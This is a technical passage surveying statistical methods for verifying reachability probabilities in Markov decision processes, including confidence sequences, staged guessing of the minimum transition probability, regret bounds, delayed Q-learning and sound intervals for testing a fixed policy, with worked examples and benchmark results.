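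A confidence sequence can also be built from bets. To test whether "go" reaches the goal with probability 0.90, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on every outcome at odds that would be fair if 0.90 were correct. A gambler who believes the probability is 0.95 multiplies the money by 0.95/0.90 ≈ 1.056 after each goal and by 0.05/0.10 = 0.5 after each fall. If 0.90 is correct, the average factor is 0.90 · 1.056 + 0.10 · 0.5 = 1, so the expected profit is zero. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching 1/δ units is then at most δ. With δ = 0.05, we can therefore reject 0.90 once the gambler has 20 units, which takes roughly 180 tries if the true probability is 0.95. The confidence sequence consists of all the probabilities that such bets have not yet rejected.

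The gambler can base each prediction on the frequencies observed so far instead of guessing 0.95 in advance, as long as each bet uses only earlier outcomes. Kueffner and colleagues use two tests of this kind, along with ready-made betting formulas that are quicker to compute. The formulas tend to give wider intervals because they correspond to games in which the gambler loses a little on average even if the tested probability is correct.

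Their own addition, the value test, avoids estimating single probabilities. Value iteration only needs the average Σ P(r) · V(r), where P(r) is the probability of successor r and V(r) is its current bound. The value test therefore bets against whole distributions over the successors. Its lower bound is the smallest average among all the distributions it has not yet rejected. If every successor has appeared at least once, the distribution with the smallest average has the form

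Q(r) proportional to N(r) / (η + V(r)),

where N(r) is the number of times r has appeared, and η is a single number that a program can find by repeated halving of an interval. Dividing by η + V(r) moves probability from successors with high values to those with low values. The upper bound works the same way in the opposite direction. Because the test covers the whole distribution, it does not have to divide its share of δ among the successors, which is especially useful for actions with many possible outcomes.

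### Dividing δ among actions before time

The usual cycle divides δ first among rounds and then among the transitions within each round. Kueffner and colleagues reverse the order by giving each state-action pair a fixed share, such as 0.05/6 in the four-state example, and its own confidence sequence. The program can then update its bounds after every step and use them to choose the next action.

This also handles random sample counts. Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the number of samples is fixed in advance, but the number of times the program has tried "go" depends on earlier outcomes. The δ/2^i schedule corrects for the number of rounds but not for random sample counts, so strictly speaking its proof also has a gap.

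Confidence sequences have no such gap. The future outcomes of "go" can be pictured as an endless list, fixed before the first simulation. The program decides how far down the list to read but cannot change the entries. With probability at least 1 − δ, a confidence sequence is correct at every position on the list, so it is correct wherever the program stops reading. Howard and colleagues point out that this holds for any random stopping point, even one that depends on later entries.

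### How many samples this saves

Kueffner and colleagues first tested the methods on individual distributions with 2 to 50 successors, drawing 100,000 samples from each. The value test was always among the most precise methods. In some cases it was more precise than Clopper-Pearson intervals that used all of δ for a single check.

They then compared 20 methods on benchmark MDPs with 62 to 345,120 states, all in the grey-box setting. They ran every method ten times on each model, with a limit of two minutes per run, and counted the samples it needed to reach a given precision. A method's score is the number of samples it needed relative to the best method on the same model, averaged over all models with a geometric mean. These six methods show where the savings come from:

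| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Algorithm of Ashok and colleagues, reimplemented | 50 |
| Rounds with Hoeffding intervals, share δ/2^i, smaller batches that double | 22 |
| Rounds with Hoeffding intervals, shares proportional to 1/i², batches proportional to i² | 6.8 |
| Hoeffding intervals for each action after every try, shares proportional to 1/i² | 3.3 |
| Stitched Hoeffding sequence for each action | 2.2 |
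| Value test for each action | 1.3 |

According to the study's abstract, the new implementation needs 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art. This figure compares the reimplemented 2019 algorithm with whichever method did best on each model. The value test alone needs about 38 times fewer samples than the 2019 algorithm (50/1.3).

Most of the improvement comes from better schedules and more frequent updates, which reduce the score from 50 to 3.3, a factor of 15. Stitching and the value test together reduce it by another factor of 2.5. Clopper-Pearson intervals with exponentially shrinking shares show the same pattern, scoring 19 when the program works in rounds and 1.6 when each action has its own grid and the program updates its bounds continually. Kueffner and colleagues suspect that up-to-date bounds help the simulations concentrate on the parts of the model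 that matter.

The scores are approximate. A run that exceeded two minutes was scored as twice the worst result on that model, which happened to the 2019 algorithm on several models and to the value test on one. Some precision targets were also very loose. On one wireless network model ε was 0.9, so the answer could be almost uninformative. In a more typical case, a network protocol model with 1,038 states and ε = 0.1, the 2019 algorithm needed about 390,000 samples and the value test about 21,000.

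Even the value test is conservative. It still uses the union bound to divide δ equally among all state-action pairs, including those that simulations rarely or never try. For the largest benchmark, which has 355,727 pairs, Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.1 requires about five times as many samples for an interval of a given width as it would for a single pair. The bounds on the value also assume that every action's outcome probabilities are simultaneously as unfavourable as the data allow, which is much less likely than any one of them being so.

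## Refining the guesses in stages when p_min is unknown

Confidence sequences reduce the number of samples, but the bounds on the value are still valid only if the user knows the support or a correct p_min. Palasamudram and colleagues drop that requirement. Their algorithm guesses p_min, computes a policy as if the guess were correct, then repeats this with smaller and smaller guesses. They prove that, with probability 1, every policy it outputs from some stage on is optimal, but the user never learns when that stage has come.

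### What happens in one stage

Stage k uses the number 2^-k for three purposes: as the guess p_k for p_min, as the precision ε_k and as the error probability δ_k. All three therefore halve from each stage to the next. A stage has four steps:

1. Run N_k simulations and add the outcomes to the counts from earlier stages. The simulations mix the previous stage's best actions with random ones.
2. Collapse every maximal end component of the partial model into a single state, after testing for missed exits with p_k in place of p_min.
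3. Reset all bounds and run 2^k · |S| rounds of bounded value iteration, where |S| is the number of states.
4. Output a policy that follows the highest upper bounds and leaves each end component by its best exit.

The algorithm needs the sets of states and actions, the start state and a simulator with resets. It needs no information about the probabilities.

Each stage recomputes the end components and bounds, so mistakes from early stages do not persist. In the variant of the four-state example where each step in the pit leads to the goal with probability 0.001, an algorithm that assumes p_min = 0.05 will probably mistake the pit for a dead end. The staged algorithm may make the same mistake at first. By stage 10, though, its guess for p_min is 0.00098, and it needs about 17,000 samples without an exit before it accepts the pit as a dead end. The probability of seeing that many samples without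 an exit is less than one in 20 million.

### Dividing δ_k among three sources of error

A stage can fail because a lower estimate is above the true probability, because a missing transition gives the partial model the wrong structure, or because the simulations visit some part of the MDP too rarely. Palasamudram and colleagues give each of these a share of the error probability:

δ_k = δ_TP + δ_EC + δ_N.

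Here δ_TP covers the transition probabilities, δ_EC the end components and δ_N the number of visits. The algorithm divides each share equally among all possible transitions, of which there are at most 1/p_k per state-action pair.

At stage 5 in the four-state example, p_k is 1/32, so the six pairs could have up to 192 transitions. If the three shares are equal, each potential transition gets an error probability of 1/(32 · 3 · 192), or 1/18,432, for each source of error. The exit test then needs 310 samples of each pair that stays inside a suspected loop.

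The algorithm of Ashok and colleagues reserves no share of the error probability for too few visits, because it reports whatever interval it has reached, and missing data only make that interval wider. Each stage here must instead produce a policy within ε_k of the best, so N_k must be large enough that even actions that look poor are likely to get sufficient data.

The proof has the same small gap as the proof for the δ/2^i schedule, because the number of samples depends on earlier outcomes. One could close the gap by fixing in advance how many samples of each pair the stage requires and ignoring any collected after that.

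### Why only finitely many stages fail

Once p_k is at or below the true p_min, the PAC method's assumption is correct, so the stage outputs a policy within ε_k of the best with probability at least 1 − δ_k. To prove this, Palasamudram and colleagues cut off every run of the collapsed MDP after r steps. The probability of success within r steps approaches the probability of ever succeeding as r grows, so they can choose r large enough that the cutoff lowers the value by at most ε_k/4. With enough samples, errors in the estimates add up to less than another ε_k/4 over r steps. The lower bound is therefore within ε_k/2 of the true value, and the same argument applies to the upper bound.

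This also requires at least r rounds of value iteration, which can delay the guarantee. In a chain of 11 states where each step moves forward with probability 0.5 and otherwise returns to the start, p_min is 0.5, so the guess is correct from stage 1. But reaching the last state takes 2,046 steps on average, and even with exact probabilities, the lower bound comes within ε_k of the true value only at stage 11. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only that such a stage exists.

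A policy within ε_k of the best is not necessarily the best. But an MDP has only finitely many policies with one fixed action per state, so there is a smallest gap between the best value and the next-best value. Once ε_k is below this gap, no suboptimal policy is within ε_k of the best, and a near-optimal policy must be optimal. (The paper also allows ε_k to equal the gap, but then the next-best policy would still qualify.)

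From then on, stage k outputs a suboptimal policy with probability at most 2^-k. By the union bound, the probability that any stage after stage n does so is at most

2^-(n+1) + 2^-(n+2) + ... = 2^-n.

If infinitely many stages fail, then for every n some stage after n fails. The probability of infinitely many failures is therefore at most 2^-n for every large n, so it is 0. This is the Borel-Cantelli lemma, which applies whenever the error probabilities have a finite sum. It does not require the stages to be independent, which matters because later stages reuse earlier data. The argument would not work with δ_k = 1/k, which also shrinks to zero but has an infinite sum. Independent stages that failed with these probabilities would fail infinitely often.

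In the four-state example, p_min is 0.05. The best policy reaches the goal with probability 0.95 and the next best with probability 0.90, so the gap is also 0.05. Both conditions are met at stage 5:

| Stage | p_k, ε_k and δ_k | Samples per pair to accept a loop | Limit on the probability of a suboptimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 7 | none |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 131 | none |
| 5 | 0.03125 | 310 | 0.03125 |
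| 10 | 0.00098 | 17,148 | 0.00098 |

The probability that any stage after stage 5 outputs a suboptimal policy is at most 1/32. If "direct" reached the goal with probability 0.949, p_min would still be 0.05, but the gap would be only 0.001. Stages 5 to 9 would then have a PAC guarantee but could still choose "direct", and the guarantee of an optimal policy would begin at stage 10.

### How small the gap can be

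If all transition probabilities are fractions, the gap cannot be arbitrarily small for a given MDP. For each state-action pair, take the smallest whole number that turns all its probabilities into whole numbers when multiplied by it. Let D be the largest of these numbers, and let |A| be the number of actions per state. Palasamudram and colleagues prove that two policies with different values in some state differ there by at least

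(2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|).

The values of a policy solve a system of linear equations. Multiplying the equations by numbers no larger than D makes their coefficients whole numbers. Solving the system with Cramer's rule then gives each value as a fraction whose denominator is at most B = (2D)^(|A||S|) · 2^|S|. Two different fractions with denominators q and q′ differ by at least 1/(qq′), so the gap is at least 1/B².

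The proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches an absorbing state. The four-state example does not satisfy this because of the loop between s0 and s1, but merging the loop into one state and dropping "detour" and "back" leaves an MDP that does. It has three states and two actions, "direct" and "go". "Direct" has probabilities 9/10 and 1/10, and "go" has 19/20 and 1/20, so D is 20. The bound is

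40^-12 · 2^-6 ≈ 9 · 10^-22,

while the true gap is 0.05. Someone who relied on the bound would have to wait until stage 70 instead of stage 5, and accepting a loop at stage 70 takes about 10^23 samples of each pair in it.

The bound cannot be calculated from p_min alone. If an action succeeds with probability 0.5001 and fails with probability 0.4999, p_min is large but D is 10,000. Two such actions can also have arbitrarily close success probabilities, so the gap can be tiny even in an MDP without rare transitions.

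### The thresholds stay hidden

The proof uses p_min and the gap, but the algorithm does not, and its output does not show whether p_k and ε_k have fallen below them. In the variant where the pit has an exit with probability 0.001, the guess p_k is too large until stage 10. If stage 5 samples the pit only the required 310 times, it misses the exit with probability 0.73. It could then return the interval 0.93 to 0.97 with a nominal error probability of 1/32. This interval would be correct for the original example but is wrong for the variant, where the value is 1.

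A policy that has not changed for many stages may still be wrong, since the simulations may not yet have sampled a rare transition that would change it.

This result is consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues that rules out a PAC guarantee for unbounded reachability without further knowledge. A PAC guarantee would require a single number of samples that suffices for every MDP of a given size. The staged algorithm has a separate sample threshold for each MDP, and these thresholds have no common upper bound.

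Guarantees of this kind also exist outside reinforcement learning. *Prediction with eventual almost sure guarantees* (2020) studies which properties of an unknown probabilistic model can be predicted with only finitely many errors. A simple example is predicting whether a coin is exactly fair. One rule predicts "fair" after n tosses if the frequency of heads is within n^(-1/3) of 0.5, and "biased" otherwise. With probability 1, this rule makes only finitely many errors, whatever the coin's bias. But if the probability of heads is 0.5001, it will usually keep predicting "fair" for about a trillion tosses. If the coin is fair, the prediction eventually stays at "fair", but no number of tosses can confirm that it has stopped changing.

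### Convergence through average rewards

Two years earlier, *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gave the first proof that such an algorithm exists. The paper translates requirements in temporal logic into long-run average rewards. For reachability, the translation can simply make the goal absorbing and give a reward of 1 for every step spent there. A run that reaches the goal then has a long-run average of 1, and any other run has an average of 0, so the expected average equals the probability of reaching the goal. More complex requirements need a reward machine, a finite-state device that tracks the relevant history.

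Their algorithm solves a series of discounted problems. Stage k uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, a precision of 1/k and an error probability of 1/k². The error probabilities again have a finite sum, so only finitely many stages fail. From stage 21 on, the detour's advantage over "direct" in the four-state example with this reward exceeds the precision.

Discounted problems have PAC algorithms that do not need p_min, so every stage has a valid guarantee for its own discounted problem. But we do not know whether the discount factor is high enough for the discounted problem to have the same best policy as the original. The algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues uses the correct objective from the start, but its early stages may rely on a false guess.

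Le and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, all policies from some finite stage on are exactly optimal. Palasamudram and colleagues understate this result when they write that the earlier work proves only that the policies get arbitrarily close to optimal. The slides for the 2026 conference talk also present the existence of such an algorithm as an open problem, although the 2024 theorem covers reachability. The 2026 work added a more direct algorithm, with thresholds that depend on p_min and the gap, and a runnable program. As with the earlier algorithm, users have no way to determine from the new one when to stop.

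The idea of guessing an unknown parameter is older still. Le and colleagues recall that Brafman and Tennenholtz, who developed a PAC algorithm for average rewards, suggested trying larger and larger guesses for the mixing time. With a fixed ε, this eventually gives policies within ε of the best. Getting exactly optimal policies also requires shrinking ε, and the mixing time depends on ε.

### Regret guarantees

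Regret is the total shortfall of all the policies used during learning. If V is the reachability value and v_k is the success probability of the policy in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

R(K) = (V − v_1) + (V − v_2) + ... + (V − v_K).

*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) gives an algorithm whose regret grows roughly as √K, so the average shortfall R(K)/K shrinks to zero. In each episode, the algorithm builds an interval MDP from the counts, follows the policy that would be best if the probabilities were as favourable as the data allow, and stops at a deadline that it recalculates each time. In a grid world, it converged in fewer episodes than the PAC algorithm of Perez and colleagues.

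The algorithm needs p_min as an input. With it, the user can calculate an upper bound on the regret and stop when the average shortfall is small enough. The bound is very conservative. In the four-state example with δ = 0.05, its largest term alone exceeds 0.05 per episode for the first 300 million episodes, even if every deadline is only two steps.

A learner can have a small average shortfall even if its latest policy is bad. Suppose it loops forever with "detour, back" in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and uses the best policy in all others. After a million episodes, it has looped in 1,000 of them and its average shortfall is 0.00095, but it will loop again in infinitely many later episodes. Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) prove in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that regret guarantees allow this in general. They also show that a PAC algorithm may remain suboptimal by ε/2 in every episode,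 since many such algorithms stop learning once they have found a policy within ε of the best.

They propose a stronger guarantee, called Uniform-PAC. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of episodes with a shortfall above ε stays within a known limit for every ε at once, so the policies converge to an optimal one. However, their algorithm is for tasks with a fixed number of steps per episode, which do not have the difficulty that rare transitions cause in unbounded reachability.

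| Approach | Needs p_min | Guarantee after a finite run | Suboptimal policies in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC (Ashok and colleagues) | yes | interval for the value, with probability 1 − δ | can remain within ε of the best forever |
| Regret (Majumdar and colleagues) | yes | limit on the average shortfall | can recur forever |
| Average rewards (Le and colleagues) | no | none for reachability | finitely many |
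| Staged refinement (Palasamudram and colleagues) | no | none unless p_k is small enough | finitely many |

Palasamudram and colleagues call regret guarantees significantly weaker than convergence in the limit, while Akshay and colleagues call convergence in the limit weaker than a PAC guarantee with known p_min. The second comparison matters more to someone who has to stop at some point and use the result.

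### Experiments on nine benchmarks

Palasamudram and colleagues tested a Python version of their algorithm on nine models from a standard benchmark collection. They ran ten trials per model, each on a single processor core with 1 GB of memory and a limit of 36 hours. They made several changes to get the algorithm to run in that time:

- The theoretical N_k is far too large to use, so the number of simulations grows only with the square of k and in proportion to the number of states found.
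- The program collects extra samples to confirm end components, because later stages would otherwise have too few.
- The number of rounds of value iteration grows in proportion to k instead of doubling at every stage.
- The program stops when a new stage narrows the interval by less than a chosen threshold, after a minimum number of stages.

The theorems therefore do not cover these runs. In particular, the stopping rule has no guarantee, because an interval can stay the same for several stages and then change.

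| Benchmark | States | States seen | Best possible | Measured success | Stage at which the policy settled | Samples until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus 2 | 272 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 397,000 |
| CSMA 2-2 | 1,038 | 93% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 2 | 569 million |
| Firewire | 623 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 3.4 million |
| IJ 3 | 7 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 55 |
| IJ 10 | 1,023 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 823,000 |
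| Pacman | 498 | 47% | 0.55 | 0.54 | 7 | 10 million |
| Dining Philosophers 3 | 956 | 46% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 35,000 |
| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 4% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 454,000 |
| Zeroconf | 670 | 14% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1 | 12,000 |

The policies settled at a median of stage 2, when the guess for p_min was still 0.25. Even if that guess were correct, the guarantee at that stage would only be that the policy is within 0.25 of optimal with probability 0.75, so the policies were much better than guaranteed. But the benchmarks are an easy test. On Zeroconf the best possible probability is 0, so every policy is optimal. On six others it is 1, which several policies may achieve. The success rates were also measured by simulation, which can show that a policy is close to optimal but not that it is exactly optimal.

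The number of stages is a poor predictor of how many samples are needed. CSMA and Rabin both settled at stage 2, but CSMA took more than 1,000 times as many samples despite having far fewer states.

On Dining Philosophers, a model of processes competing for shared resources, the policy settled at stage 2, but the bounds on the value only began to close around stage 16. Palasamudram and colleagues suggest that this is because the gap between policies is usually much larger than the worst-case bound. Another reason is that choosing the better of two actions takes far less data than bounding its value. In the four-state example, after 200 tries each of "go" and "direct", "go" has the higher success frequency with probability about 0.97. Narrowing the interval for "go" to 1/32, with the error probabilities of stage 5, takes about 21,500 tries.

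### When the user needs a bound

If the user can justify a value for p_min, the stages are unnecessary. A PAC method using that value gives a valid interval directly, without running simulations for guesses that are too large.

Without such a value, the staged algorithm is still a good way to search for a policy. Fresh simulations of that policy can then give a lower bound on its success probability. This bound does not require knowing p_min and is valid even if the policy came from too early a stage.

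An upper bound on the probability of failure is harder to get. With the pit as the target, the algorithm searches for the most dangerous policy and eventually finds it, but at any given stage the upper bound may be low only because the algorithm has not yet sampled the transition that makes a policy dangerous.

The user can still report a conditional bound, such as "Unless some transition has a probability below 1/1,024, no policy falls into the pit with probability above 0.11." The data can support this statement at stage 10 because it includes the guess as a condition. If the user sets δ_k to 0.05 · 2^-k, the error probabilities of all stages add up to 0.05, so with probability at least 0.95, the conditional statements from all stages are true. Someone who knows the system then has to judge whether it could have a rarer transition.

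## How many simulations to budget

A user who needs a valid bound can use theory to calculate, before the first run, a number of simulations that is enough for every MDP of a given size. Far fewer are usually needed in practice, but the user finds out how many only while simulating. If time runs out before then, the useful figure is the precision reached so far.

In the four-state example, the precision and error probability at stage 5 of the staged algorithm are both 1/32. The theoretical number of runs is about 6 × 10^19. If the simulations take the best-looking action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise, about 24,000 runs are typically enough to narrow the interval to that precision.

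### Delayed Q-learning

In 2014, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, adapted a reinforcement learning method called delayed Q-learning to unbounded reachability. It estimates values directly and never estimates a transition probability. For each state-action pair, the program stores an upper bound, a lower bound, a running total for each bound and a counter. It then works as follows:

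1. Whenever a simulation takes action a in state s and arrives in state t, the program adds t's current upper bound to one total and t's lower bound to the other.
2. After m tries of the pair, it divides both totals by m.
3. If the average of the upper bounds is below the pair's stored upper bound by more than 2ε̄, where ε̄ is a small margin, the average plus ε̄ becomes the new upper bound. The lower bound rises in the same way. The program ignores smaller differences.
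4. It resets the totals and the counter and starts again.

Every successful update moves a bound by more than ε̄, so each bound can change at most 1/ε̄ times. After failed attempts, the program stops trying to update a state-action pair until some other bound changes. This limits the total number of attempts, so the allowed error δ can be divided among them.

The difficulty is the size of m. With E for the largest number of actions in any state, the 2014 paper sets

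ε̄ = ε · (p_min/E)^|S| / (12|S|)

and makes m roughly proportional to 1/ε̄². The margin has to be this small because information travels backwards through the MDP one step at a time. If the goal is |S| steps away and each step succeeds with probability p_min, a change in the value near the goal shrinks by a factor of p_min at every step on its way to the start. A program with a larger margin might ignore the change before it got there.

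For the four-state example with ε = δ = 0.05, ε̄ is about 4 × 10^-10 and m is about 10^20. No bound can change until the simulator has tried a single action m times, which would take three million years at a million steps per second.

Recognising loops takes even longer. The method treats a set of states as an end component if they keep recurring in one very long simulation. Its formula requires a simulation that circles between s0 and s1 to run for about 10^53 steps. The exit test accepts the same loop after 152 samples of each staying pair.

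Ashok and colleagues calculated how many steps pass before the first update on their benchmarks. For a consensus protocol with 272 states, the number is about 10^338. By comparison, the universe is about 10^26 nanoseconds old. Brázdil and colleagues tested only a companion algorithm that knows all the probabilities, because they could compare it more meaningfully with the model checker PRISM.

Brázdil and colleagues repaired the proof in an extended version published in 2025. The 2014 paper wrongly claimed that the algorithm eventually follows a near-optimal policy. Its argument for this also applied a statistical bound for independent events to dependent ones, and the original work on delayed Q-learning contains a similar mistake. The new proof doesn't use that claim and shows directly that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two bounds are correct and come within ε of each other. The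 guarantee on the interval therefore holds even if the policy used for sampling is poor.

The corrections hardly affect the number of simulations needed. If we ignore the loop, the new constants reduce m for the four-state example by a factor of about four, to 2 × 10^19. The authors describe their bounds as impractical and present the result as a proof that such a guarantee is possible.

### Why the worst-case number of runs is so large

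The staged algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues also has a theoretical number of runs per stage, N_k, that is far too large to use. N_k depends on how many samples of each transition the proof requires and on how rarely a run might provide one.

For the second quantity, they prove that a single run includes any given reachable transition with probability at least

(μ · p_k / |A|)^|S|,

where μ is the probability of choosing an action at random and |A| is the number of actions per state. With μ = 0.1, p_k = 1/32, two actions and four states, this is about 6 × 10^-12, or once in 170 billion runs.

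In reality, the rarest transition in the example turns up about once in 190 runs. It is the fall into the pit after "direct", which is rare because the simulations usually prefer "detour". (If every action is random, the rarest transition is the fall after "go", which happens about once in 60 runs.) Correcting the worst-case assumptions one at a time shows where the difference comes from:

| Assumption | Chance of seeing the fall after "direct" in one run |
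|---|---|
| Four steps, each with a disfavoured action and an outcome of probability 1/32 | 0.000000000006 |
| One step is enough | 0.0016 |
| The outcome has probability 0.1 | 0.0050 |
| The loop allows further chances to take "direct" | 0.0053 |

Almost all of the error comes from assuming that a run has to pass through every state on the way to the target. This is true of some systems, such as a long chain in which every step requires the action that looks worse. Someone who knows only the number of states and actions cannot rule out such a chain before the first run, so N_k has to allow for it.

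The required number of samples per transition is also too high. It is

s_k = 32 · ln(2/δ_P) · r² / (ε_k² · p_k^(2r)),

where δ_P is the error probability allowed for one transition and r is the number of steps after which the proof cuts off each run. Once the loop in the example has been collapsed, one step is enough, so r = 1 and s_k is about 350 million. Dividing by 6 × 10^-12 gives the 6 × 10^19 runs mentioned above. Even with the true frequency of once in 190 runs, the formula would ask for 67 billion.

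The exponent 2r makes s_k grow exponentially with the length of the run, but only because the proof lets the error in the value grow by a factor of up to 1/p_k at every step. A more careful calculation weights each successor by its probability, so each step adds at most 2c/p_k to the error, where c is the margin of the estimates. This replaces p_k^(2r) in the formula with p_k².

Ashok and colleagues derived a similar number for their 2019 algorithm, with |S| · r in place of r. They need each batch of simulations to succeed with probability only 1/2, because the algorithm can run another batch.

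### What the 2019 algorithm achieved in half an hour

For practical use, Ashok and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations per round instead of the theoretical number. They tested 16 combinations of model and property, 11 with MDPs and five with two-player games. They gave each test 30 minutes on a single processor core and repeated it ten times.

As black boxes, six of the 16 reached an interval narrower than 0.1. As grey boxes, 15 reached an interval narrower than 0.01. These MDPs show the range of results:

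| Model | States | Explored as a black box | Black-box interval | Grey-box interval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacman | 498 | 47% | 0.548–0.556 | 0.551–0.551 | 0.551 |
| Rabin 3 | 27,766 | 4% | 0.974–1 | 1–1 | 1 |
| Consensus | 272 | 100% | 0.069–0.240 | 0.104–0.113 | 0.108 |
| Wireless network | 2,954 | 100% | 0.133–1 | 1–1 | 1 |
| Dining Philosophers 3 | 956 | 21% | 0–1 | 1–1 | 1 |
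| Firewire | 83,153 | first round unfinished | 0–1 | 0.497–0.503 | 0.5 |

The share of states explored is a poor predictor of the result, and so is the size of the model. The algorithm solved Rabin after exploring 4% of the states but made little progress on the wireless network after exploring all of them. An appendix to the study includes a Markov chain with only 41 states, designed to make value iteration converge slowly. On this chain, the black-box test never finished the first round, and the grey-box test gave an interval of 0.109 to 0.987.

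The black-box successes are also weaker evidence than they seem. In four of the six, the true value is 1 or 0.9999, so the initial upper bound of 1 was already accurate and only the lower bound had to move. The upper bound had to fall substantially only for Pacman and for Zeroconf, a protocol for assigning network addresses. Showing that failure is unlikely requires lowering the upper bound in this way.

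These 2019 figures are a rough baseline because the program divided δ incorrectly. With later statistical methods, Meggendorfer and colleagues reduced the number of simulations needed by two orders of magnitude on one model, and Kueffner and colleagues reduced it 50-fold on average.

### Choosing precision, round length and a time limit

The target precision should depend on the decision that the result will inform. Suppose a designer expects a value of about 0.95 and needs to show that it is at least 0.92. If the expectation is right, any correct interval narrower than 0.03 is enough. If the requirement is 0.94, the interval must be narrower than 0.01, which takes about nine times as many simulations.

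A pilot of a few hundred runs with random actions helps set the budget by showing how long a run takes and how often each action comes up. In the example, an interval of width 0.03 for "go" requires about 17,300 tries with the one-sided Hoeffding margin and the δ_T of 0.00042 used earlier. Random runs use "go" a third of the time, so the first estimate is about 52,000 runs. Repeated checks can roughly double this number, while Clopper-Pearson intervals and simulations that favour good actions reduce it. In a larger model, doing the same calculation for the few actions that matter most gives at least the order of magnitude.

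Ashok and colleagues suggest short rounds for a quick impression and longer ones when a specific precision is required, though they did not test this. The first round should be short enough to finish in the time available. On four of their models, a round of 10,000 runs took longer than the half hour available, so the program never calculated any bounds. With shorter rounds it did calculate bounds, but they did not improve, so a short first round is useful mainly as an early warning.

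Later rounds should include more simulations than earlier ones, because the interval eventually stops shrinking if every round is the same size and the share of δ halves each round. If each action has its own confidence sequence, the statistics don't depend on how the simulations are divided into rounds, and only computing time limits how often the program can recalculate the bounds.

Once the interval is shrinking steadily, its width is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the time spent. If it has width w after time t, reaching ε takes a total of about

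t · (w/ε)².

The black-box interval for the consensus protocol was 0.171 wide after 30 minutes, so a width of 0.05 would take about six hours. If that exceeds the time limit, the user can stop early and report the wider interval, which has the same error probability. If the user instead executes the whole procedure ten times and reports only the narrowest interval, the probability that it is wrong could be as high as 10δ, so each execution would need an error probability of δ/10 to keep the overall probability at most δ.

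### Signs of trouble

The time estimate is useless if something other than imprecise probabilities keeps the interval wide. The most common sign is an upper bound that stays at 1. That bound may be correct, as it was for half of the 2019 benchmarks, in which case the lower bound shows whether the program is making progress. Otherwise, the user can follow the actions with the highest upper bounds from the start state. These actions usually lead to a loop that the program has not yet accepted or to a state it has hardly sampled.

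For suspected loops, it helps to list the staying pairs that have too few samples for the exit test. In the example, "back" comes up in only about one run in 20 once the simulations favour the best actions, so collecting 152 samples takes about 3,000 runs. With p_min = 0.0001, the test requires about 140,000 samples, or 2.8 million runs. Directing some simulations to the undersampled pairs then takes far fewer runs than continuing to favour the best actions.

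Ashok and colleagues expected rarely visited parts of end components to be the next bottleneck and proposed giving them a larger share of δ. This helps only moderately, because the number of samples needed depends on the logarithm of the share. Making the share ten times as large would reduce the number from 152 to 107.

Large unexplored regions are harmless if the interval is narrow, as with Rabin, because the upper bound already allows for unexplored states leading to the target. If the interval is wide, the unexplored regions may be the reason. A few runs with more random actions can show whether poor early estimates have kept the simulations out of a region.

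A quick calculation can also show whether more simulation is likely to help. The program solves the current partial model again, assuming that every successor has already appeared. The new interval has no guarantee, but if it is much narrower, the main problem is not knowing which successors are possible. For Dining Philosophers, half an hour of black-box simulation left the interval at 0 to 1, while knowing the number of successors gave the exact answer. In such cases, asking the system's designers which outcomes each action can have may help more than another day of simulation.

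## Checking one trained policy

Often the policy already exists, for example as a trained neural network, and the tester only needs to check how it behaves. Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, so the tester no longer has to search over actions. For many questions, the tester doesn't have to estimate transition probabilities either and can just run the policy many times and record how often it succeeds.

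### Whole runs as trials

Suppose the property has a step limit, such as "reach the goal within 1,000 steps". Every run then ends in success or failure. If each run starts afresh from the start state, the runs are independent and each succeeds with the same unknown probability p, like tosses of one biased coin. This also holds for policies that act at random or have a memory, as long as the memory is cleared between runs. It does not hold if the policy keeps learning during the test.

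With k successes in n runs, the two-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr(|k/n − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. ε is the largest distance between the estimate and p, so the interval is 0.02 wide. Reducing δ to 0.001 only about doubles the number of runs, to 38,005, but reducing ε to 0.001 multiplies it by 100.

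The formula contains neither p_min nor the number of states. Daca and colleagues compare this to an opinion poll, whose precision depends on how many people answer and not on the size of the population. The tester also doesn't need to see the states. In the earlier example of a robot whose motor is jammed in half of all runs, pooling the attempts gave the wrong answer of 1. Counting whole runs of up to ten attempts gives the correct answer of about 0.5.

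The tester must choose the policy before the test runs begin. A developer who tests 20 policies and reports only the best result has 20 chances of a lucky result, so each test needs an error probability of δ/20.

### Which intervals are sound

Many programs calculate the interval in a way that is wrong more often than they report. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, call a method sound if its interval contains p with probability at least 1 − δ whatever p is. The textbook interval, also called the Wald interval, does not meet this standard. For δ = 0.05 it is

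k/n ± 1.96 · √((k/n)(1 − k/n)/n).

If a policy fails in 1% of runs, there is a 60.5% chance that 50 runs contain no failures. When that happens, the 95% Wald interval for the failure probability contains only 0, so the interval misses the true value at least 60% of the time instead of 5%.

| Method | Sound | Runs for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald, Agresti-Coull, arcsine, logit, Wilson without correction | no | |
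| Wilson with continuity correction | not for all p | |
| Hoeffding (also known as the Okamoto bound) | yes | 18,445 |
| Clopper-Pearson | yes | at most 9,701 |

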